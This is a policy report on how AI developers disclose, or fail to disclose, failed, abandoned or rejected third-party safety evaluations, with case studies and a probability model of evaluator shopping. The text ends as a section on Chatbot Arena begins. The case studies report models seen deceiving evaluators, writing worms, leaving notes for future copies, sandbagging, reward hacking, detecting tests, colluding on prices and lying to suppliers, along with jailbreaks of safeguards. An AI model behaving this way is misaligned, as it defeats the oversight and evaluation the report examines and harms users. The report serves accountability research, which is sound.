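# Disclosure of failed or rejected third-party safety evaluations by AI developers

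## What is a third-party safety evaluation, and how can its result go unreported?

A third-party safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, by an organisation that the model's developer neither owns nor controls. Evaluators look for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They also try to break the safeguards and watch for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deception. Much of this work happens shortly before the model's release, so the evaluator needs the developer's permission to start and often to publish.

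The practice is recent. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported outside tests of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. The British government set up its own testing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the same year and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Outsiders usually learn the results from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The developer may give an evaluation that went badly a page there, a sentence, or no mention at all. This report asks what developers must disclose about such evaluations under the law, their contracts or their own promises, and what they should disclose, given that some details are trade secrets and others would help an attacker. Withheld evaluations seldom leave a public trace. Some contract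 terms, policies and voluntary disclosures are on record, but much of the rest has to be inferred from them.

### Who does the testing

Some evaluators are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Others are businesses, including the security firm Irregular and Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. Governments also run evaluators, including AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such government bodies, NAAIMES, which published guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent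 checks on AI, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

These bodies are funded differently. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A government institute needs no fee and can bring national-security knowledge to a test. It may also have its own reasons for not disclosing results. When AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it was still working out how to share findings related to national security, even with the developer.

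Developers also want different things from outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, lists three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by independent methods, and providing expertise that the developer lacks. In the third, the outside expert designs tests for the developer's internal use. People may not expect a public report from that work, and the developer can keep an unfavourable result (a finding that a model or safeguard is less safe than the developer claims or hopes) private without anyone breaking a promise.

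### Evaluation and audit

In this report, an "evaluation" is a test of a model or its safeguards. "Audit" is a broader term for an outside check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the study of organisations as well as models, and reserves "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training.

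An evaluation tests a model, for example by giving it a set of virology questions, while an audit checks the developer's conduct, such as whether it ran every test that its safety policy promises. An undisclosed evaluation is a fact about the company, so testing the same model again, however well, will not reveal it. An auditor who can read the company's contracts and correspondence might find it.

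Such auditors hardly exist yet. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in their full sense had not begun. They did count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer with nearly the access of an employee, may narrow the gap. Reuters reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic.

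### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and wants an outside test of how far it could help someone make a pathogen. The engagement, meaning the agreement and all the work done under it, runs from the first phone call to the system card. A result can go unreported at any stage.

The developer chooses the evaluator and when to involve it. If it expects a bad result, it can choose a more lenient evaluator, try several until one suits it (evaluator shopping), or skip the evaluation. If no evaluation takes place, there is no result to withhold, and readers of the system card would have to notice that an evaluation is missing. That is hard when some cards don't even name the evaluators the developer used, as Brundage and colleagues found.

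The developer and the evaluator agree on which risks to test, on which version of the model, and for how long. The time allowed can by itself determine how much the evaluator finds. AISI's early plan had three tiers: automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting; a standard tier with some manual work, which takes one to two weeks; and deep testing by experts, which can take several weeks. Developers often allow less. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outside testers commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and cut its scope to fit, but then received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

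A narrow scope reduces the chance of a finding rather than hiding one. Readers can allow for this only if someone tells them about the limitation. They know about the lost day in the Astra case because SecureBio follows AEF-1 and disclosed it. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, similarly asks evaluators to state which risks a test addresses and the contexts to which its results apply.

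**Getting access.** In the pathogen case, the evaluator would want a version of the model that answers every request, even harmful ones, because a refusal hides what the model knows. AISI asks for both this version and the one meant for release, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off and train the model further. OpenAI has given some testers versions with fewer safeguards, and has given others records of the model's reasoning. Most evaluators in the survey by Brundage and colleagues had only the access an ordinary customer gets, which may not be enough to reveal a dangerous capability.

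Access can also end early during testing, because the release date moves or the parties fall out. An evaluation that starts but stops before producing the planned result is abandoned, whichever side ends it. The evaluator may be the one to withdraw. SecureBio, for example, reserves the right to decline a job if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. The evaluator may have no right to mention the partial results from an abandoned evaluation. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published classify both the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential.

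Before AISI gets access to a model, it writes and approves its methods, a draft of the report and the form of the headline claims it expects to make. It does this for speed and quality control, but if AISI or the developer published a dated plan of this kind, readers could also see which results should exist.

Evaluators tell the developer what they have found before release so that it can fix the model, which is much of the point of testing early. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that AISI and CAISI found and developers fixed before release. But a finding shared on a call and fixed within the week may never appear in a written report. The public then sees the fixed model and never learns how it performed when the evaluators first tested it, or how close the release date was. Nobody outside the two parties can count how often this happens.

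A result can go unreported because the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation. In the invented case, the evaluator tests the version of the 3rd of the month, and the developer releases the version of the 20th. If the report is unfavourable, the developer can answer, perhaps truthfully, that it describes a model nobody will use. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models and called it an open scientific question how similar a proxy must be. After release, companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access for a fresh test, so an outside conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI's published terms treat the outputs of any version not yet released to the public as confidential, so publishing a bad result on a discarded version may require the company's written consent.

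Before publishing, the evaluator sends its draft to the developer. The developer may have only a right of redaction, which lets it remove specified passages, or it may have editorial control, which lets it decide what the report says. OpenAI reviews and approves outside publications, and says it does so for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the risk that, where a developer can refuse publication, the only disclosure may be a statement that a review took place. It also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as an exception, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval.

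An evaluator with permission to publish may still choose not to. SecureBio issues its own report for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it decides when that is. It also withholds biological details that could help an attacker, and commits to saying whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. This differs from selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and holding back others because of what they show. SecureBio does not let developers redact unfavourable findings, but outside readers cannot tell from a missing passage why it was removed.

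The **system card**, the developer's summary, comes last and is often the only part that reporters and customers read. The developer can leave out an awkward finding or mention it without the number, and the developer and evaluator may disagree about what to include. SecureBio publishes its report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Brundage and colleagues note that without a separate report, readers cannot tell whether negative findings were "softened or withheld".

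The published terms and accounts of practice show all these ways a result could go unreported. Showing that a developer has used one of them to bury a bad result would require evidence from particular cases.

### Three meanings of "failed"

A "failed evaluation" can mean that the model did badly, that the test did not work, or that the developer would not accept the finding. A rule that made developers disclose failed evaluations would cover different evaluations depending on which meaning it used.

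A safety evaluation has worked if it shows that a model does badly. The term "failed evaluation" can mislead, because in a test of dangerous capability the bad result is a high score. In one example that became public, AISI's experts found a single attack that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every harmful request they tried from OpenAI's set. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the attack. For a result like this, readers need to know which version and which safeguards the evaluator tested, what the developer changed afterwards, and whether anyone outside the company tested the change.

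A score from a faulty test is weak evidence about the model, whether the score is high or low. The questions may be unsolvable, or the answers may have been in the training data. The model may refuse the task, or score points through a shortcut that the designers missed (reward hacking). For example, METR estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

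Errors can also make a model look safer than it is. When AISI raised the computing budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million, so the smaller budget would have understated the model's abilities. Other results remain ambiguous even after a careful check. Apollo Research, which tests for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, and the model answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test, compared with none in the comparison set.

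If a test was faulty, the developer should disclose that it took place, what went wrong, and whether the result probably overstates or understates the risk. If the developer leaves the test out without saying so, readers may assume that someone measured the risk and found nothing.

The remaining sense is rejection, where the evaluation is complete but the developer disputes the findings, sets them aside or declines to use them. The developer may be right to do so, since evaluators make mistakes. Readers need to see the finding in the evaluator's own terms, alongside the developer's reasons for rejecting it. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It asked outside reviewers to criticise its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could train the model to do, then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why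 it had not adopted the others. Those recommendations were about method, and are easier to publish than a finding that a model is dangerous.

The last two senses are hard to separate in practice, because a natural way to reject an unwelcome finding is to say the test was broken. Suppose the evaluator in the pathogen case reports that the model gave dangerous help, and the developer replies that the questions were badly written and the safeguards were switched off. Both statements could be true, and the finding could still matter. If the developer alone decides whether the test was valid, it can classify an unfavourable result as a technical fault and not report it. METR's correction is easier to trust because the evaluator made it, and readers can see both figures and the reason for the change.

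## Which AI evaluations are known to have been unfavourable, abandoned or withheld?

Five cases since late 2024 have enough public documentation to show what happened when an outside evaluation went badly or was not completed. In one, the evaluator advised against deploying the model. In another, the evaluator stopped before reaching a conclusion. Two involve tests that ran short or did not take place, and in the fifth, a government never published the findings. No source reports evaluator shopping in any of the five cases.

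### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model (a copy saved partway through training) for deception and sabotage. Apollo largely followed the methods of its earlier papers. In most of its tests, it gave the model a goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and observed whether the model would deceive people or undermine their controls to achieve that goal.

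The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, and it sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also underperform on purpose if it found information that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. However, it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems, and its attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed. Apollo did not think it capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming, but still advised against deploying it, either to customers or within Anthropic.

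Anthropic disclosed this itself by including Apollo Research's summary in the model's system card. Apollo also quoted from the card on its own site, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*.

Anthropic largely accepted the findings and had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It blamed most of the behaviour on the snapshot following harmful system prompts far too readily, a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo did its tests. Anthropic had accidentally left the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts out of training, but it did not think this was the fault's only cause. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that artificial details such as toy company names left the absolute level of risk uncertain. It still called the increase over the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. Anthropic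 then changed the training in several ways and released the finished model.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on that finished model, and the card gives Apollo's findings only for an earlier version that Anthropic discarded. Anthropic relied mainly on its own automated audit, in which one AI system plays a user and probes another, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. In a separate test, Anthropic used system prompts that would deceive the end user, such as one asking the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final model's compliance returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. These results are real evidence that the fix worked, but they come only from Anthropic.

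A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive that advice and then not rehire Apollo for the final model. The contributor praised the card overall and thought companies that neither admit nor guard against such risks were far worse. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had been criticised in the preceding months for publishing model cards late or not at all.

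Anthropic worked with Apollo again on later models, which suggests that the missing retest was not a sign that it wanted a more lenient evaluator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, lists Apollo among the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later that year. Anthropic also used Apollo for Claude Opus 4.6.

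### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received two early versions of Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it ended the evaluation without giving a formal assessment.

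Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model disclosed this in a short statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. The statement ends with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The warning matters because a developer could truthfully have printed only that Apollo found no egregious misalignment, and most readers would have taken that for a pass.

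Anthropic released the model under the third level of its own safety standard and said it remained interested in further testing with Apollo. The card was public by 6 February, 13 days after Apollo first had access. Anthropic made its first corrections to the card that day.

AISI tested the same model for three working days and did reach a conclusion. It found no instance of the model sabotaging AI safety research. In AISI's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated less often than its predecessors did, in 2.3% of interactions compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The low rate seems inconsistent with what Apollo saw. But when AISI asked directly, the model was better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use. Given two conversations, it picked out the test 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Given one test conversation,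 it recognised the conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% and 15%.

AISI published its findings with a warning that this complicates them, and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Apollo faced a similar difficulty and declined to give any findings. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who counted only completed evaluations would see AISI's reassuring result and nothing from Apollo.

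The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* argues that Anthropic buried Apollo's withdrawal "as a procedural footnote" when it should have been an alarm. This criticism is partly fair. Anthropic gave the withdrawal its own numbered section and did not soften the wording, but the section is on page 119 of a system card that runs to more than 200 pages, and the abstract does not mention it.

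The same card contains an incidental unfavourable finding from a capability test. Andon Labs was measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model achieved the best result yet. It also colluded with competitors on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and told customers about refunds it had not paid. Its system prompt included an instruction to do whatever it took to maximise profit, and Anthropic was not certain how far that wording explained the behaviour. Anthropic advised its own customers to be more careful than with earlier models about prompts that focus on one narrow measure of success.

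### Tests cut short or suspended

SecureBio had four of the five agreed business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By SecureBio's count, which NPR reported, those four days spanned six calendar days. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, it had access for eight calendar days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored above all the human experts on its fixed question sets. The model's results on longer tasks, where it has to carry out work instead of answering questions, were strong but less conclusive. A shorter access period probably harms results on those tasks first, because they take longer to run and check.

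Nobody has shown that OpenAI shortened the Astra test to avoid a result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that outside tests are rushed because the companies hold all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes limited time as a general problem, along with limited access and information, and argues that it can lower an evaluation's rigour and the confidence anyone should place in it. If SecureBio believes its access was insufficient, its rules require it to say so in its public report and describe how this probably affected its judgement of risk.

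OpenAI went ahead with the release and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Another outside evaluator, the security firm Irregular, did make an unfavourable finding about Astra public. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, described a sharp increase in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Among other things, Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working attack that ran code on the server. Irregular left out the technical details because some of the flaws Astra found may still be present in systems people use. This omission protects the public without changing the report's conclusion.

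In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had disclosed on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If those breaches were the reason, the halt was a sensible safety measure, since a test that can reach other people's systems is itself a hazard. But a model released during such a pause may reach customers without any outside test of its cyber abilities, and they will know that only if the developer tells them.

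### The unpublished NIST exercise

The remaining evaluation was withheld most completely, and no AI developer made that decision. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break the safeguards of several AI systems at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, the exercise was part of a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it with NIST. The targets were Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

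The organisers later described the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). 457 people enrolled in an online round, where they tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organisers picked the testers for the conference from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. The four companies had applied to have their systems tested. The exercise was also meant to find out whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was a useful guide for this kind of testing.

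The teams found 139 new ways round the safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also reportedly found some of the categories in the government's AI 600-1 document too vague to apply. The count of 139 covers four very different systems and does not by itself show how serious the weaknesses were.

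The participants wrote a report that was never published. One of them confirmed this in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which adds only that the time was January 2025 and that readers can draw their own conclusions. The evidence about why it was withheld is weaker. Several unnamed people told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government may not be the whole explanation. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In their paper a year after the event, Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as their partner for the online round but identify their conference partner only as an "undisclosed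 U.S. government partner".

Company representatives attended, so the four developers could learn about the weaknesses in their own systems. Everyone else went without this information, including the many businesses that had built products on Llama, whose weights are free to download. A rule requiring only developers to disclose outside evaluations would not have made this report public, because the government held it.

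### How often companies name their testers

These cases became public one at a time. Two surveys of company practice give a broader view, although both depend heavily on what companies choose to report. For its late 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute examined the outside testing of one model from each of eight developers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
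| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR, SecureBio and AISI | Approval needed for work done before release; not needed for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Used but not named | Google DeepMind writes the reports internally |
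| xAI, Grok 4 | Used but not named | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Evaluators may publish after release without approval |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned |

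Five of the eight reported outside testing, and three of those named the testers. If a developer says it used independent experts but does not name them, nobody can ask them whether the published account is complete.

Developers that gave testers more time were not always more open about who they were. xAI reported giving its testers more than five weeks but did not name them. OpenAI named nine testers, and the longest any of them had was between two and three weeks.

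Companies' answers can change quickly between surveys. In the Future of Life Institute's earlier survey, from July 2025, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) wrote that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. It also ticked four different publication arrangements, including a promise to reproduce evaluators' reports without redactions and a right to redact them. Both can be true only if the terms differed between evaluators, which nobody can check without their names. Neither Zhipu nor OpenAI chose the option that findings remain internal, but OpenAI did state that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

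*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. There were few outside testers, and the same ones appeared repeatedly across different developers.

### How often companies respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues, examines what companies do once an outside finding is public. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the paper classes 211 of them as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

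The researchers then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific measure in proportion to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

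The 86% figure is about public documentation, not the share of findings that companies ignored. A developer that fixes a problem quietly, or without mentioning who found it, counts as having given no response. In the Opus 4 case, for example, Anthropic wrote that the fix had taken several different changes to the model's training, but it did not credit them to Apollo, and it presented Apollo's findings as a match for what it had already seen in its own tests. A strict reader might conclude that the changes were not a response to Apollo at all. The figure still describes a real problem for outsiders, because if a company does not connect a fix to a finding, they cannot tell whether the weakness was fixed, and they have no particular fix to ask another evaluator to check.

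### Why the rate of suppression is unknown

None of this yields an estimate of how often developers suppress unfavourable evaluations. The Belfer researchers started from published reports, so their count excludes unpublished ones. The known cases are likewise limited to those that somebody chose to reveal. Anthropic disclosed three of the five, and SecureBio disclosed the lost day. The NIST exercise became widely known in August 2025, about ten months after it took place, because people involved talked to a journalist.

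The public record alone does not show what share of unfavourable results a developer has disclosed. If five unfavourable results from outside evaluations are public, the developer may have received five and disclosed them all, or received fifty and disclosed one in ten. People outside the company cannot tell which unless they learn how many evaluations there were and how they ended.

For the same reason, the cases cannot be used to rank the companies. Anthropic appears in three of them, more than any other developer, but this may only mean that it discloses more. A developer that never hires an outside evaluator, or never mentions one, does not appear at all. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the system card did not mention any safety testing before release. Transformer thought DeepSeek had probably done none, but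 conceded that it might have run tests and withheld the results, and that outsiders could not know.

The shortage of leaks is weak evidence that developers rarely suppress results. Under confidentiality terms like OpenAI's, an evaluator who saw an unfavourable result suppressed could not report it without getting the company's permission or breaching the contract. Few known cases are therefore to be expected whether developers rarely suppress results or often do so and evaluators keep to their contracts.

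## How much can selecting among evaluators or results mislead readers?

Nobody knows how often developers withhold unfavourable results, but basic probability shows how far the practice would mislead readers. The error can be large even if every evaluator is honest and every published report is accurate. Any pressure on evaluators' judgement would increase it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a hazard that each evaluator has the same chance, d, of finding. If k evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them find it is d^k, so the chance that at least one misses it and writes a clean report is 1 − d^k. If d is 0.6, the chance of at least one clean report is 40% with one evaluator and 78% with three.

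To interpret a clean report, readers also need to know how common hazards are and how often evaluators raise false alarms. In this invented example, 30% of models have the hazard, and an evaluator wrongly reports the hazard in 10% of the models without it.

If 300 of 1,000 such models are hazardous and each developer uses one evaluator, 120 of the hazardous models and 630 of the safe ones get a clean report. Of those 750 clean reports, 120, or 16%, belong to hazardous models. A reader who initially put the chance of hazard at 30% therefore has good reason to feel reassured by a clean report.

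If each developer instead uses three evaluators and publishes one clean report whenever it has any, about 235 hazardous models and 699 safe ones will have a clean report. A model with a clean report then has a 25% chance of being hazardous, not much below the initial 30%. A reader who assumes there was only one evaluator will still put the chance at 16%, and nearly twice as many hazardous models will have a clean report as when each developer used one evaluator.

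For a prior probability p and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

P(hazard, given a published clean report) = p(1 − d^k) / [p(1 − d^k) + (1 − p)(1 − f^k)]

| Evaluators used | Chance that a hazardous model gets at least one clean report | Probability of a hazard after one published clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 22% |
| 3 | 78% | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | 28% |
| 10 | 99% | 30% |

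With ten evaluators the published report is worthless, because almost every developer could produce one, whatever its model was like.

The 25% is an average over developers in very different positions. More than half of the models it covers had clean reports from all three evaluators, while others had one clean report and two that reported a hazard. This last combination occurs in about 130 of the 300 hazardous models and only 19 of the 700 safe ones, so a reader who learned of it would put the probability of a hazard at 87%. A reader who sees the same clean report could therefore put that probability at 16%, 25% or 87%, depending on what they know about the other two evaluators.

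### Why the full record is enough

A developer might hire evaluators one at a time and stop at the first clean report. If it publishes every report in the series, stopping there doesn't mislead readers, even though it looks like rigging because a developer that can keep paying will eventually get a clean report.

Suppose the first two evaluators found a hazard and the third did not. The probability of that sequence is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144, if the hazard is real, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009, if it is not. The sequence is therefore 16 times as likely if the hazard is real, which raises a reader's estimate that it is real from 30% to 87%. If the developer had hired all three evaluators at once, any one of them could have produced the clean report. Both probabilities would then be three times as large, and their ratio would still be 16.

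The developer decided to stop because of results that readers can also see, so the decision gives readers no further information about the model. It would if the developer had stopped for a private reason, such as an internal test suggesting that the next evaluator would find something worse. Readers would then need to know about that test too.

Seeking a second opinion does not show bad faith either. In the example, the first evaluator reports a hazard in 250 of the 1,000 models, and 70 of those reports are false alarms. A developer that believes it has received one of the 70 has good reason to ask another evaluator. If the second evaluator finds nothing and both reports are public, the probability of a hazard is 53%, which seems fair when two equally good evaluators disagree.

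### When evaluators and models differ

Real evaluators are not independent of each other. If three of them use the same question set and prompting method, they will tend to miss the same hazards. In the extreme case all three always agree, so the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. But three clean reports then provide no more evidence than one, leaving the probability of a hazard at 16%, whereas three from independent evaluators would lower it to about 4%. Readers therefore need to know both how many evaluators there were and how much their methods overlapped.

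What each evaluator tested for matters at least as much. Suppose one evaluator reports a hazard and two report nothing. If all three tested whether the model helps with biological weapons, the probability of that hazard is about 34%, because the two clean reports nearly offset the positive one. If the other two tested for cyberattacks and deception, their reports are irrelevant to the biological hazard, and its probability is 72%. In both cases, the developer could truthfully announce that "two of three evaluators found no serious risk".

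Evaluators also vary in skill, so a developer that knows which ones are weak can get a clean report without hiring several. If an evaluator finds only 20% of hazards, with the same 10% rate of false alarms, its clean report lowers the probability of a hazard only from 30% to 28%. A clean report from an evaluator that finds 90% of hazards lowers it to 5%. A shorter test or poorer access can have the same effect as choosing a weaker evaluator.

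The calculation also assumes that every evaluator tested the same model, but developers often repair a model after an unfavourable result. Suppose the first evaluator finds a hazard, the developer changes the model, and a second evaluator finds nothing. If the change did nothing, the probability of a hazard is still 53%. If such changes remove a real hazard half the time, the probability falls to 20%, because the first finding may no longer apply to the changed model.

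After a failed evaluation, a developer can train the model to pass the evaluator's tests without fixing the underlying fault, so a retest by the same evaluator with the same questions may be too easy. A second evaluator with different methods would give better evidence, provided the developer can't hire several such evaluators and choose whose results to publish.

### Ratings shopping

Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled an issuer that can obtain several ratings before selling an asset and disclose only the most favourable. Each agency gives an honest and unbiased estimate, but the published ratings in the model are still too high on average because the issuer chooses which ones to publish.

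The issuer's gain depends on how much the agencies disagree. If they always agree, the issuer gains nothing by paying for a second rating. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings overstates the asset's quality by an average of a little over half the standard deviation of those errors. Doubling the disagreement doubles the gain. Agencies agree about simple assets and disagree about complex ones, so issuers have an incentive to shop for ratings when their assets are complex.

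Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain the timing of the inflated ratings before the financial crisis. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain the timing. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that the assets had become harder to rate. In their model, more competition among agencies makes the bias worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

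AI evaluation resembles the complex case. Its methods are new, and capable evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, as AISI and Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. This gives developers a reason to shop, though it is not evidence that any of them has. The field needs more evaluators for other reasons, but adding them would also give a developer that wanted to shop more reports to choose from. Better methods would make shopping less likely to succeed. If evaluators in the worked example found 95% of hazards instead of 60%, the chance that at least one of three would give a hazardous model a clean report would fall from 78% to 14%.

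In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, investors take the published rating at face value. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) instead models investors who understand that issuers choose which ratings to publish. The outcome then depends on whether investors know which ratings exist. If they know that an agency produced a rating and the issuer doesn't publish it, they assume it was bad. An issuer with a middling rating would rather publish it than let investors assume the worst, so issuers disclose every rating that investors know about.

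In the worked example, a reader who knows that the developer used three evaluators but sees only one clean report can infer that the other two were unfavourable, because a developer with three clean reports would have published them all. The reader can therefore arrive at 87% without reading the missing reports. This inference is less reliable in AI than in credit ratings, because developers and evaluators sometimes withhold a report for security reasons.

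If investors don't know whether other ratings exist, an issuer can hide a bad rating and look like one that never requested it. Investors who understand this will discount all published ratings, so they are not fooled on average. But they are less able to distinguish good projects from bad ones, and some money goes to the wrong projects. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that rules requiring disclosure would help.

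Secrecy also harms honest issuers, and it would harm honest AI developers too. Suppose half of developers use one evaluator and publish whatever it reports, while the other half use three and publish only a clean report. A reader who knows this but cannot tell the two groups apart should put the probability of a hazard at 21% after any clean report. For a developer in the first group, the probability is 16%, but the developer cannot prove that it used only one evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If the terms also required companies to disclose how many auditors they had approached, they would help the companies that approached only one.

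### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The closest measured case in AI concerns rankings of capability, not safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and the resulting leaderboard became one of the best-known rankings in the industry.

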